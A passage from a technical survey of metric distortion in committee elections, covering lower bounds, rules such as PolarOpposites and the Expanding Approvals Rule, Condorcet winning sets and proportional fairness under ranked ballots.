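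A rule with finite distortion must therefore elect Z and leave out X or Y. But the first fifty voters could be at point 0 with X, the next fifty at point 1 with Y, and the last voter at point 2 with Z. Whichever candidate the rule leaves out, fifty voters are at distance 1 from their nearest member, for a total of 50. With the committee {X, Y}, the last voter would be at distance 1 and everyone else at 0, for a total of 1, so the ratio is 50.

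Lotteries do no better, because electing {X, Y} with any positive probability makes the expected ratio infinite. A lottery with finite distortion must therefore always elect Z, and its expected ratio in the second layout is also 50. With n voters, where n is odd, the ratio is (n − 1)/2, so 1,001 voters give 500. Replacing X, Y and Z with blocks of q candidates extends the argument to every q with k/3 < q ≤ k/2, because the committee then has room for any two blocks but not all three.

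The examples again don't depend on zeros or ties. If X and Y are a small distance apart in the first layout, the ratio from leaving out Z still has no upper limit. In the second layout, the voters at Y are equally far from X and Z, but moving Z slightly outwards removes the tie and reduces the ratio by as little as we like.

For two seats, Anshelevich and Zhu had already proved a lower bound that grows in proportion to n. Some papers also call this case unbounded. Burkhardt and colleagues, for instance, write that no algorithm using only rankings has bounded distortion for the total cost with two seats. This is correct if "bounded" means bounded by a number that doesn't depend on the number of voters. But for any fixed number of voters, the best distortion is finite, whereas for three seats and q = 1 it is infinite with only four voters.

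### PolarOpposites

Caragiannis and colleagues obtain a finite bound for q above k/3 and up to k/2 with a rule they call PolarOpposites.

1. Choose any voter i and seat her top q candidates.
2. For every other voter, find the member of that voter's top q whom i ranks lowest. Choose the voter j for whom this candidate is lowest on i's ballot, and seat j's top q as well.
3. Fill any remaining seats with anyone.

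In the 101-voter election, if the rule starts with one of the first fifty voters, it seats X. The other voters' favourites are X, Y and Z, and that voter ranks Z lowest, so the committee is {X, Z}. Starting with a supporter of Y gives {Y, Z}, and starting with the last voter gives {X, Z}. The rule elects Z in every case, as any rule with finite distortion must.

To bound the distortion, let W be the elected committee, O the best committee and Tⱼ voter j's top q. Say that two voters overlap if some member of O is among the q nearest for both of them. If v and j overlap, the inequality from the previous proof gives

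cᵥ(Tⱼ) ≤ cᵥ(O) + 2cⱼ(O).

Suppose first that i and j don't overlap. Their nearest members fill 2q places in O, leaving fewer than q, so every other voter v overlaps with i or j. Since W contains both Tᵢ and Tⱼ, v's cost for W is at most cᵥ(O) plus twice i's or j's cost for O.

If i and j do overlap, all of Tⱼ is within cᵢ(O) + 2cⱼ(O) of i. The rule chose j because her favourites include the one farthest from i, so everybody else's favourites are within that distance of i too. We can now get from any voter v to a candidate in Tᵢ in three steps. The first goes from v to one of her own favourites, a distance of at most cᵥ(O). The second goes from there to i, and the third from i to one of i's favourites, which adds at most cᵢ(O). Altogether,

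cᵥ(W) ≤ cᵥ(O) + 2cᵢ(O) + 2cⱼ(O).

This bound holds in both cases. Voters i and j have their own top q on the committee, so W costs them no more than O does. Adding up the bound for the other n − 2 voters gives

SC(W) ≤ SC(O) + 2(n−2)(cᵢ(O) + cⱼ(O)) ≤ (2n−3) × SC(O).

Caragiannis and colleagues prove a looser bound of 4n + 1 because their route is slightly longer. When i and j overlap, the route ends at one of j's favourites instead of one of i's, which gives cᵥ(O) + 2cᵢ(O) + 4cⱼ(O). When they don't overlap, the route goes through a third voter. In both cases, each voter's cost rises by at most 4 SC(O), and summing over n voters gives the bound. With 101 voters, this bound is 405, the shorter route gives 199, and the lower bound is 50. All three grow in proportion to n, so no rule can improve on PolarOpposites by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

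That doesn't make PolarOpposites sensible for a large electorate, because it ignores how many voters share each opinion and can let a single ballot decide who gets half the seats. But the lower bound shows that every rule with finite distortion must give Z one of the two seats because of that ballot, even if a million voters rank Z last. An organiser who finds this unacceptable has to give up finite distortion for the nearest-member cost, not just PolarOpposites. The rule leaves some freedom if 2q is less than k. With nine seats and q = 4, the two voters' favourites take at most eight, and the organiser can fill the rest by any method without affecting the bound.

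### When the worst-off voter's cost matters

For q up to k/3, the maximum cost is no easier to approximate than the total. In the impossibility proofs, the best committee gives every voter a cost of zero and the elected one gives some voter a positive cost, so the ratio is infinite for the worst-off voter too. The version with gaps g and h also applies to the maximum cost, since only one voter has to travel whichever candidate the rule leaves out. *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (Gadekar, Gionis and colleagues, 2025) starts from this impossibility for three or more seats. It adds minimum quotas for demographic groups and lets the rule query some distances, because rankings alone are not enough.

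Unlike the total cost, the maximum cost allows constant distortion for q above k/3 and up to k/2. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that PolarOpposites achieves this, without giving the constant. The bound above shows that the distortion is at most 5, since cᵥ(O), cᵢ(O) and cⱼ(O) are all at most the highest individual cost under O, and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The 101-voter example doesn't contradict this, because in the second layout the worst-off voter has a cost of 1 under every committee, so the fifty voters who lose their favourite raise only the total cost.

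PolarOpposites can reach the factor of 5. Put voters at −4, 0 and 2 and candidates at −3, 1 and 3, with two seats and q = 1. If the rule starts from the voter at 0, it seats her favourite, the candidate at 1. She is equally far from the other two candidates, and the voter at 2 is equally far from the candidates at 1 and 3. If both voters break their ties unfavourably, the second seat goes to the candidate at 3. The voter at −4 is then 5 away from her nearest member, although choosing the candidates at −3 and 1 would have put every voter within 1 of a member.

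No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3. Let voter 1 rank A, B, Z, voter 2 rank B, A, Z, and voter 3 rank Z, A, B, again with two seats. Suppose voter 3 is at the same point as Z and extremely far from A and B, while voters 1 and 2 are extremely far from Z. Then the rule must elect Z, which leaves one seat for A or B. If it leaves out A, voter 1 could be at distance 1 from A and 3 from B, with voter 2 at distance 1 from both. The worst-off voter's cost is then 3 instead of 1, and leaving out B is just as bad with the roles reversed. The best factor for a deterministic rule is therefore between 3 and 5.

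When the voters elect two of themselves, Burkhardt and colleagues' procedure lowers the factor to 2 in any metric. It takes only one round, electing any person and whomever that person ranks last. If these two are nearest to different members of the best pair, everyone's distance to one of them is at most twice the optimal maximum cost. If they are nearest to the same member, the distance between them is at most twice that cost, and so is everyone else's distance to the first person, because the second is the farthest from the first.

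Pulyassary and Swamy study the sum of the t largest individual costs, an objective between the total and the maximum. For q up to k/3, the ratio is infinite for every t, because only one voter in the four-voter example has a positive cost. For q above k/3 and up to k/2, applying the bound for PolarOpposites to the t worst-off voters gives a factor of at most 2t + 1 for t ≥ 2. In the 101-voter example, a committee that includes Z gives at least t voters a cost of 1 for any t up to 50, while {X, Y} gives only one voter that cost, so no rule can guarantee a factor below t. For the ten worst-off voters, an organiser can therefore guarantee a factor of 21 for an electorate of any size, but no rule can guarantee a factor below 10 once there are at least 21 voters.

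## Comparing the committee with the best single candidate

The impossibility results for the nearest-member cost compare a committee with the best committee of the same size. *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (Banihashem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker comparison, with the best single candidate. Voter i's cost for a committee W is still her distance d(i,W) to its nearest member, but the ratio is SC(W) divided by the voters' total distance to that candidate.

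Comparing the committee with the best single candidate makes a large difference in the example with four voters and three seats. In layout A, leaving out Y1 gives a total of 1 when the best committee has a total of 0, so the usual ratio is infinite. The best single candidate has a total of 5, so the new ratio is 0.2. In general, any committee that includes the Plurality Veto winner has a ratio of at most 3, because the winner alone achieves that and adding members never raises a voter's distance to the nearest one. The ratio is bounded again because the comparison uses a single candidate shared by all the voters. The question is how far below 3 the extra members can bring the ratio.

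### When the comparison is fair

The comparison suits a designer who would choose one candidate if the distances were known but can choose several because they aren't. Suppose a city needs one clinic but hasn't surveyed where its residents live. The ratio then shows how many clinics the city would have to open to make up for the missing survey. Clustering researchers often use this kind of comparison, in which an algorithm may open more centres than the solution it is compared with.

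Comparing a committee with the best single candidate is a poor test of whether the committee uses its seats well. In the earlier election with sixty voters at 0 and forty at 10, the best single candidate, A1, has a total distance of 400. The committee {A1, A2} beats this benchmark with a total of 360, even though it gives both seats to the majority and {A1, B} would have a total of 0.

A low ratio also doesn't mean that the committee is a good shortlist for a single post. Suppose voters form three equal groups, each located at the same point as its own candidate, at distance 1 from a compromise candidate z and 2 from each of the other groups. The committee of the three groups' candidates has a total distance of zero, but electing any one of them alone gives a total distance a third larger than electing z.

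Banihashem and colleagues show that a rule that elects seven members has no finite guarantee against the best committee of four, a benchmark between the best single candidate and the best committee of seven. This is true even when the voters and candidates all lie on a line.

### Two members on a line

If voters and candidates lie on a line, two members are enough for a ratio of 1. Banihashem and colleagues prove the stronger result that a rule can always choose two candidates that include the best single candidate.

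The rule first uses the ballots to work out the order of the relevant candidates and the median voter's favourite, *b*. Let *a* and *c* be the candidates next to *b* on the left and right. The best single candidate is always the nearest one to the median voter on one side or the other, so it must be *a*, *b* or *c*. Suppose that, among these three, at least as many voters rank *a* first as rank *c* first. Then *b*'s total distance is no higher than *c*'s, because replacing *c* with *b* brings each supporter of *a* closer by the full distance between *b* and *c*, takes each supporter of *c* farther away by at most that distance, and takes no supporter of *b* farther away. The rule can therefore drop *c* and elect *a* and *b*.

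This argument requires the candidates to be at different points, which Banihashem and colleagues' definition of a metric ensures. If candidates can share a point, the committee can do worse than the best single candidate, as the five ballots from the Plurality Veto example (abcd twice, bacd, cdba and dcba) show. The median voter's favourite is b, and a and c have two supporters each, so the rule may elect {a, b}. But in the earlier layout, with a and b at one point and c and d at another, the committee's total is 7 and c's is 3. Voters 1 and 2 rank a above b there only to break a tie, so they need not be to the left of b. An organiser should therefore count on a ratio of 1 only if voters can reliably tell even very similar candidates apart.

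Keeping the worst-off voter close to a member takes a larger committee. Let D be the greatest distance from any voter to the best single candidate. The two outermost voters are at most 2D apart, so every voter is within D of one of them. Each outermost voter is within D of her favourite. Electing these two favourites therefore puts every voter within 2D of a member.

The guarantee is weaker than D because the two favourites may lie beyond the outermost voters. Adding the next candidate inwards from each favourite solves this, because the committee then includes the first candidate inside the voters' range at each end. These two are at most 2D apart, so any voter between them is within D of one, and every other voter has her favourite on the committee. Four members therefore give a ratio of 1. With three members, the rule can add an inner candidate at only one end. The gap between that candidate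 and the favourite at the other end can be as wide as 3D, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the ratios of 2 for two-member committees and 1.5 for three-member committees are the best possible. For two members, suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, a, c; and voter 3 ranks them c, b, a. Voter 1 is at −1 and voter 3 is at 1. For each candidate the rule might leave out, the table gives a layout in which leaving that candidate out is a bad choice.

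| Left out | Position of a | Position of b | Position of c | Position of voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In each layout, the unelected candidate is within distance 1 of all three voters, but one voter is 2 away from both elected candidates. The layouts contain ties, which Banihashem and colleagues remove by moving the points slightly.

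### Committees that few voters would overrule

When voters and candidates do not lie on a line, a useful property of a committee is being α-undominated, which means that for each outside candidate, at most a fraction α of the voters prefer that candidate to every member. (Some papers require strictly less than α.) With α = 1/2, such a committee is called a Condorcet winning set, after the Condorcet winner, a single candidate who beats every other by a majority.

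In June 2026, Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, proved that an α-undominated committee has a ratio of at most

(1 + α)/(1 − α).

The proof extends the head-to-head formula from the first section. Let c be the best single candidate. If c is on the committee W, the ratio is at most 1. Otherwise, let S be the set of s voters who prefer some member of W to c, so s ≥ (1 − α)n. Write d(c,W) for the distance from c to the nearest member of W. For a voter j in S whose favourite member is w,

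d(c,W) ≤ d(j,c) + d(j,w) ≤ 2d(j,c).

Averaging over S gives d(c,W) ≤ 2 SC(c)/s. Voters in S are at least as close to W as to c. Each of the other n − s voters can reach W by going through c, which adds at most d(c,W) to her distance from c. Hence

SC(W) ≤ SC(c) + (n − s) × 2 SC(c)/s = (2n/s − 1) × SC(c),

and substituting s ≥ (1 − α)n gives the bound.

An organiser can apply this to real ballots by counting, for each outsider, the voters who prefer that outsider to every committee member. On the five ballots above, two voters prefer c to both members of {a, b}, so α is 2/5 and the ratio is at most 7/3. For {a, c}, only voter 3 prefers b to both members and only voter 5 prefers d to both, so α is 1/5 and the ratio is at most 1.5. The ratio is exactly 1.5 if a is at −2, b at 0, c and d at 2, voters 1 and 2 at −1, voter 3 at 0, and voters 4 and 5 at 1, because the committee's total distance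 is then 6 and b's is 4.

### Leaving out one candidate

Suppose there are seats for all but one of the m candidates. If the rule leaves out the candidate with the fewest first places, at most n/m voters prefer that candidate to the whole committee. Putting α = 1/m into Peters's bound gives

(m + 1)/(m − 1) = 1 + 2/(m − 1),

which is 1.22 for nine members out of ten. Banihashem and colleagues had already proved this by a direct argument, and they also showed that no deterministic rule can do better, even in the plane.

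The lower bound uses an example in the plane with m voters close together at the centre and all m candidates close together far to the left, at distance L. Tiny differences in height make each voter prefer a different candidate. If the rule leaves out candidate j, we can move j and j's supporter to the same distance on the right without changing any ballot. The other m − 1 voters are still about L from every candidate, but j's supporter is now 0 from j and about 2L from the other candidates. Each committee member's total distance from the voters is therefore about (m + 1)L, while j's is about (m − 1)L. So in the plane, unlike on a line, a committee must include every candidate to be sure of including the best one.

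For the maximum cost, j's supporter can move to 2L while j stays at L. This voter is then 3L from the committee, while every voter is within about L of j. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a ratio below 3 unless it elects every candidate. Electing any voter's favourite candidate alone already guarantees a ratio of 3, so adding members without electing every candidate does not improve the worst-case guarantee for the worst-off voter.

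### How many members it takes

The value of Peters's bound for smaller committees depends on which α a committee of k members can always achieve. One member is not enough to guarantee any α below 1. If six voters rank six candidates in a cycle, each starting one place later than the last, then for every candidate there is another whom five of the six voters prefer. With longer cycles, this fraction gets as close to 1 as we like. In the six-voter cycle, two opposite candidates form a Condorcet winning set.

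Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, who introduced these sets in 2011, asked how large they must be in general. Their upper bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Some candidate always beats at least half of the others head to head. With 1,000 candidates, seating that candidate, removing everyone they beat and repeating gives a winning set of at most ten members. They also found an election with 15 voters and 15 candidates in which no two candidates form a winning set.

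A paper on a related problem (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2020) implied that 32 members always suffice, for any number of candidates. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) lowered this to six, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) to five.

*Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Elkind, Lang and Saffidine with the conjecture that three always suffice. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, October 2026) still described it as an open question whether three or four are enough. It proved that three suffice when there are fewer than nine candidates, using an exhaustive computer search that covers any number of voters.

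More is known if the voters and candidates lie in a plane. In *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, De Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026) prove that four members suffice for ordinary straight-line distance. They also prove that three suffice when voters elect some of themselves and the distance is either the sum of the differences on two issues or the larger of the two. Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel had earlier claimed that three suffice for these two distances even when the candidates are not voters. Banihashem and colleagues repeat that claim, but Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel have since corrected the number to four.

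For the distance ratio, a Condorcet winning set isn't enough. With α = 1/2, Peters's bound is 3, which the right single candidate achieves alone. Getting below 3 this way requires a smaller α, and Song and colleagues' five members provide it. Their theorem gives, for any t between 0 and 1, a committee of k members with

α ≤ 1 − t + tᵏ.

For k = 5, the best choice is t ≈ 0.67, which gives α ≈ 0.465 and a ratio of at most 2.7384.

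The proof compares candidates with random draws from a lottery. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) illustrate this in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* by having each voter line up the candidates as blocks between 0 and 1, from least to most liked. The width of each block is that candidate's probability in the lottery, so the point where the block begins is the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to a random draw.

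There is a lottery under which each candidate's block begins above t for at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters. Under any lottery, a randomly drawn candidate's block begins at or above t for any given voter with probability at most 1 − t. A fixed-point theorem provides a lottery that selects only candidates whose blocks begin that high for the most voters. No candidate's block can then begin that high for a larger fraction of voters than the average for a random draw, which is at most 1 − t.

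If we draw k members from this lottery, the chance that all their blocks end at or below t for a given voter is at most tᵏ. So for some committee, this happens for at most a fraction tᵏ of the voters. Every other voter has a member whose block ends above t, so she can prefer an outsider to the whole committee only if the outsider's block begins above t. For any given outsider, this is true of at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters. Adding the two fractions gives the bound.

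For large k, it is better to draw some members first and then choose the rest for the voters the first ones serve badly. Song and colleagues' method then gives α ≤ 4.91/k, so the ratio is at most 1 + 9.82/(k − 4.91) for k ≥ 5. (Peters's paper uses the older constant 9.82 in place of 4.91.) The ratio approaches 1 as the committee grows, and for 100 members it is at most about 1.10.

### What no committee of k can guarantee

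Peters also proved a converse. Suppose a fraction γ of the n voters prefer an outsider x to every member of W. Use the metric from the first section, in which each voter is at distance 1 from x and everyone she ranks above x, and at distance 3 from everyone else. The nearest committee member is then at distance 3 from each voter who prefers x to all of W, and at distance 1 from each other voter. The committee's total distance is therefore (1 + 2γ)n, compared with n for x. Hence a committee with a ratio below 3 − ε must be (1 − ε/2)-undominated. For {a, c} in the five-ballot example, γ = 1/5, so the ratio is between 1.4 and 1.5 by the two theorems.

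To turn this into a lower bound for every rule, we need an election in which, whichever k members are chosen, many voters prefer the same candidate outside the committee. Charikar and colleagues give such an example and credit it to a 2014 post by Sam Zbarsky. The example generalises the 15-voter election of Elkind, Lang and Saffidine.

Take k + 1 parties in a circle, each with t candidates, who also form a circle. There is one voter for each choice of a starting party and a starting place on the party lists. She ranks the parties in order around the circle from her starting party, and the candidates within every party in order from her starting place. With k members spread over k + 1 parties, some party X has at most one member on the committee, and the party just before X has none. (Otherwise every party would have a member, or at least two to make up for an empty party before it, and the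 committee would need k + 1 members.)

If X has one member, consider the candidate just before that member on X's list. All voters who start with X or with the party before it prefer this candidate to the whole committee, except those whose starting place is the member's own. If X has no member, they all prefer X's first candidate. Either way, the fraction who prefer an outsider is at least

(2/(k + 1)) × (1 − 1/t).

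With k = 2 and t = 5, this is 8 of 15 voters, so no pair is a Condorcet winning set. As t grows, the fraction approaches 2/(k + 1), and Peters's converse then gives a lower bound of

1 + 4/(k + 1)

on the ratio any deterministic rule can guarantee with k members. Jia and Peng (2026), in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, state the same bound for lotteries with equal chances over k entries. The argument needs many more candidates than seats, so it doesn't contradict the lower ratio for committees that leave out only one candidate.

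| Members | α always achievable | Guaranteed ratio | No rule can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | Just under 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Just under 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.53 | Just under 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 2.43 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 1.36 |

For two to four members, Peters's bound is above 3, and the guarantee in the table comes from a two-candidate lottery instead.

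Charikar and colleagues conjecture that the fraction 2/(k + 1) is always achievable. If true, this would lower the guaranteed ratio to 7/3 for four members and 2 for five, but the ratio for three members would stay at 3. Zilberstein and colleagues have proved the conjecture for elections with fewer than nine candidates and for committees that include at least eight ninths of the candidates.

Random ballots allow a much smaller α than the circular ones. If every ranking is equally likely and there are many voters but a fixed number of candidates, Lin and colleagues report that a suitable committee of k members almost always exists for any α above 1/(k + 1). Peters's bound is then close to 1 + 2/k, or 1.4 for five members. If the candidates greatly outnumber the voters, the threshold is 1/k, and the bound for five members is about 1.5. Real voters don't rank at random, but these figures suggest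 that a guarantee calculated from actual ballots will often be well below 2.74.

### Finding the committee

The proof that five members suffice doesn't give a simple way to choose them. The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable lottery exists but gives no practical way to find it, and the proof then shows only that the committee is among the lottery's possible draws. The proof for six members has the same drawback, though its lottery comes from the equilibrium of a two-player game.

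For a small committee, one can try every possibility. With 30 candidates there are 142,506 committees of five, and checking each one only requires counting ballots. The search also finds the lowest α for the actual election, which may be far below 0.465. The search becomes slow for larger committees, and Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an election has an α-undominated committee of a given size.

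There is not yet a procedure like Plurality Veto that an organiser could explain to voters, and Charikar and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. Working with distances can't avoid this problem. Peters's converse shows that any rule that keeps a small committee's ratio at least a fixed amount below 3 also finds an undominated committee for some fixed α below 1.

The converse also rules out the shortcut of considering only candidates whom somebody ranks first. Seddighin and Seddighin describe an election in which every voter has a different favourite and all of them rank the same candidate z second. With 1,000 voters and a committee of any five favourites, the other 995 voters prefer z to every member, so the ratio can be as high as 2.99. Plurality Veto never elects z because nobody ranks z first.

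### Two candidates and a lottery

For two-member committees, the best general guarantee comes from Seddighin and Seddighin's two-candidate lottery, which elects one candidate, a, with probability p and another, b, otherwise. Its expected total is at most (3 − ε) times the optimum, where ε is the same positive constant for all elections.

If we give both candidates a seat, each voter's nearest-member cost is the smaller of her two distances. This can't exceed any weighted average of them, so

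SC({a, b}) ≤ p SC(a) + (1 − p) SC(b) ≤ (3 − ε) × SC(o),

where o is the best single candidate. The pair therefore has a ratio below 3 as a committee too. The same argument applies to a lottery over any number of candidates. Peters uses it to show that the possible winners of any lottery with distortion below 3 − ε form a (1 − ε/2)-undominated committee. The circular election with three parties forces a ratio of 7/3 for every pair, which is why two-candidate lotteries can't beat 7/3 either.

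The proven ε is far too small to matter in practice. Reducing 1/ε to 1 by repeatedly taking natural logarithms would take at least 4,005 steps, whereas four steps are enough for 10⁸⁰. Seddighin and Seddighin did not try to find a larger constant. However, their method can find the best two-candidate lottery for a given set of ballots in polynomial time, and the guarantee for those ballots may be much better.

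It is certainly better when one candidate is popular. If a fraction r of the voters rank b first, Seddighin and Seddighin guarantee a ratio of

3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²),

which is 2.98 for r = 0.1, 2.85 for r = 0.25 and 7/3 for r = 0.5. They pair b with a candidate a chosen by a version of Plurality Veto in which all voters have equal veto power but only the first places of voters who don't support b count.

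To see why this works, let P be the total distance to o for b's supporters and Q the total for everyone else. Candidate b can be much worse than o only if P is large, because b's supporters are at least as close to b as to o, so o can't be far from b unless it is also far from them. Candidate a can be much worse only if Q is large, because the veto argument charges a's extra cost to the voters whose first places counted. In numbers,

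SC(b) ≤ P + Q + 2P(1 − r)/r and SC(a) ≤ P + Q + 2Q/(1 − r).

If half the voters rank b first, the extra terms are 2P and 4Q. Electing b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3 makes the expected extra term at most 4/3 of P + Q, which gives a bound of 7/3. Seating both candidates guarantees the same bound without randomization. If we know only that half the voters rank some member first, then α ≤ 1/2, for which Peters's bound is 3.

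Seddighin and Seddighin's two candidates may need to be chosen with unequal probabilities. Cai and colleagues conjectured that a fair coin toss between two candidates is enough to beat 3, and this was still open in November 2026. The shortest list known to beat 3 when every entry is equally likely is Jia and Peng's, which has 164 entries and may repeat candidates. It follows that 164 seats are enough to beat 3 under the sum cost if one candidate may hold several seats.

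## Representing large groups in proportion to their size

For the nearest-member cost, one voter without a nearby member can make the distortion infinite. An organiser can avoid this by promising a nearby member only to groups of at least n/k voters, which seems reasonable because a committee of k members has one seat for every n/k voters. Chen, Fain, Lyu and Munagala introduced this idea in 2019 for clustering with known distances. *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection* (Kalayci, Kempe and Kher, 2023) gave the first constant guarantee from rankings alone.

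### Groups large enough to claim a seat

A committee W is γ-proportionally fair if, for every group of at least n/k voters and every unelected candidate c, at least one voter v in the group has

d(v,W) ≤ γ × d(v,c).

The condition requires only one satisfied voter in each group, but it applies to every group of this size. Dissatisfied voters therefore cannot form such a group by themselves, so for each outside candidate c, fewer than n/k voters are more than γ times as far from the committee as from c.

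In the election with four voters and three seats, a group needs at least n/k = 4/3 voters to claim a seat. Whichever candidate the rule leaves out, only one voter prefers that candidate to the whole committee. Every committee is therefore proportionally fair with γ = 1, although every rule has infinite distortion in this election. If the candidates are clinics, a proportionally fair choice can still leave one village 10 kilometres from the nearest chosen clinic.

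In general, we cannot avoid a factor above 1. To get γ = 1 from rankings, we would need a committee that is α-undominated for some α below 1/k, and the circular elections in the previous section rule this out for two or more seats. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) notes a similar problem for a stronger condition, which lets a large group propose several candidates at once.

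The threshold n/k is called the Hare quota. With one seat, it equals the whole electorate, so almost any candidate passes. The Droop quota, the smallest whole number above n/(k+1), is stricter, and with one seat it is a majority. Real elections, such as those for Scottish councils, use the Droop quota more often, as Kellerhals and Peters (2025) point out in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*.

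With the Droop quota, proportional fairness can conflict with finite distortion. In the earlier election with two seats and 101 voters, a rule with finite distortion must elect Z because of a single ballot. But the Droop quota is 34, so X's fifty supporters and Y's fifty supporters can each claim a seat. If the rule leaves out Y, the fifty voters who rank Y first could all be at the same point as Y and one unit from everyone on the committee, which violates the condition for every finite γ. The same argument applies to X. A proportionally fair rule must therefore elect {X, Y}, the one committee that finite distortion rules out. Most organisers would probably find {X, Y} the more sensible result.

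### The Expanding Approvals Rule

Aziz and Lee (2017), in *The Expanding Approvals Rule*, designed a rule for proportional elections that also works well here.

1. Choose a quota, such as n/k, and give each voter a weight of 1.
2. In round r, count each voter as approving her top r candidates.
3. If the voters who approve some unelected candidate have a total weight of at least one quota, elect that candidate and reduce those voters' weights by exactly one quota in total. Repeat this step until no candidate qualifies.
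4. Go on to the next round, and stop when all k seats are full.

An election adapted from Aziz and Lee has nine voters and three seats, so the quota is 3. Voter 1's top three candidates, in order, are a, b, c. Voter 2's are b, c, a, and voter 3's are c, a, d. Voters 4 to 9 all have e, f, g as their top three. To avoid fractional weights, the rule reduces the weights of three voters to zero each time it fills a seat.

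| Round | Weight behind each candidate | Elected | Voters used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e 6; a, b and c 1 each | e | 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | f 3; a, b and c 2 each | f | 7, 8, 9 |
| 3 | a and c 3 each; b 2; d 1 | a, after a tie with c | 1, 2, 3 |

Six of the nine voters together get two seats, and the other three get one. Repeated Plurality Veto, which suits the sum cost, would elect e, f and g if those three voters rank these candidates last.

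Kalayci and colleagues analyse the version that uses up whole voters and rounds n/k up. Rounding up can waste seats. With two seats and the five ballots from the Plurality Veto example (abcd twice, bacd, cdba and dcba), the quota is 3. The first three voters fill one seat, but the other two can't reach the quota, so the second seat may go to anybody. With the Droop quota of 2, the rule elects a in the first round and c or d in the second. Fractional weights also avoid the problem, since each seat then uses exactly n/k.

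The usual rule for proportional elections from rankings is the single transferable vote (STV), which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places whenever nobody reaches the quota. If k quotas of voters all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in any order, both STV and the Expanding Approvals Rule elect at least k candidates from that set, or the whole set if it has fewer than k. But extra support can hurt a candidate under STV. In a single-seat example from Aziz and Lee, a has 35 first places, c has 33 and b has 32. STV eliminates b, and a then beats c by 51 to 49. If two of c's supporters move a to the top of their ballots, STV eliminates c instead, and a loses to b by 40 to 60. Under the Expanding Approvals Rule, with a suitable tie-break, a winner who moves up a ballot keeps the seat as long as the other winners' places on the ballots don't change.

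### From places on a ballot to distances

The rule uses only ranks, but Kellerhals and Peters proved that its committee is also close to large groups in distance. Their proof considers a group of at least one quota and an unelected candidate c. Let i be the voter in the group who ranks c lowest, in place r. By round r, the whole group approves c. Since c never won a seat, some voter j in the group must already have used some of her weight to elect a committee member w, whom she ranks in her top r.

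Voter i's top r candidates are all within d(i,c) of her. The route from j to c to i to any of these candidates has length at most d(j,c) + 2d(i,c). At least r candidates are therefore that close to j, and since w is among her r nearest,

d(j,w) ≤ d(j,c) + 2d(i,c).

Going from i to c to j to w then gives

d(i,w) ≤ d(i,c) + d(j,c) + d(j,w) ≤ 3d(i,c) + 2d(j,c).

Let x be d(i,c)/d(j,c). Voter j is at most 1 + 2x times as far from w as from c, and voter i at most 3 + 2/x times. The first bound rises with x and the second falls, and both equal 2 + √5, or about 4.24, at x ≈ 1.62. At least one of the two voters is therefore satisfied with γ = 4.24.

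Kalayci and colleagues had proved a weaker factor of (5 + √41)/2, about 5.70, for the same rule. They also showed that no deterministic rule using only rankings can guarantee less than 2 + √5, so the factor in the later proof is the best possible for such rules. Their example has three seats and two distant groups, each with three voters and three candidates. Within each group, the ballots form the three-voter cycle from the first section. One group gets at most one committee member. If it gets none, no finite factor holds, so suppose it gets one, a. The distances within that group could then be as follows.

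| Ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: a b c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 2: b c a | 4.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3: c a b | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.62 |

Voters 2 and 3 make up a quota, and both are 4.24 times as far from a as from c.

When distances are known, the corresponding method is Greedy Capture. It draws a circle around every candidate and grows all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains a quota of unused voters, its candidate wins a seat and uses up those voters, along with any others the circle reaches later. Suppose a group of at least a quota of voters prefers an unelected candidate c, and δ is the greatest distance from any of them to c. By the time the circles have radius δ, the circle of some elected candidate w must have reached a voter j in the group, or c would have won a seat. So j is within δ of w, and the voter farthest from c is within 2δ + d(j,c) of w. If x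 = δ/d(j,c), then j is at most x times as far from w as from c, and the farthest voter is at most 2 + 1/x times as far. The smaller of these two ratios is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

The best lower bound with known distances was 2 for seven years, until *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) raised it to 2.1508 in June 2026 with a computer search. The example it found requires some voters to stand where no candidate does. In August, *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) showed that the best possible factor is 2 if every voter's position is also available as a candidate, as when a group elects some of its own members. ChatGPT generated the proof, which first finds a fractional committee that no large group would reject and then rounds it to a real one. In general, having only rankings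 raises the best possible factor from between 2.15 and 2.41 to 4.24, which is less than double. The loss is greater for distortion, where known distances would allow a ratio of 1 but rankings alone allow no finite ratio.

### Giving larger groups more seats

Proportional fairness doesn't guarantee that large groups get seats in proportion to their size. Suppose 99% of the voters live in one city and 1% in another, and there are 100 seats. A committee with one member from the large city and 99 from the small one can satisfy proportional fairness with γ = 1, because every voter has a member nearby. The Expanding Approvals Rule wouldn't elect this committee, though.

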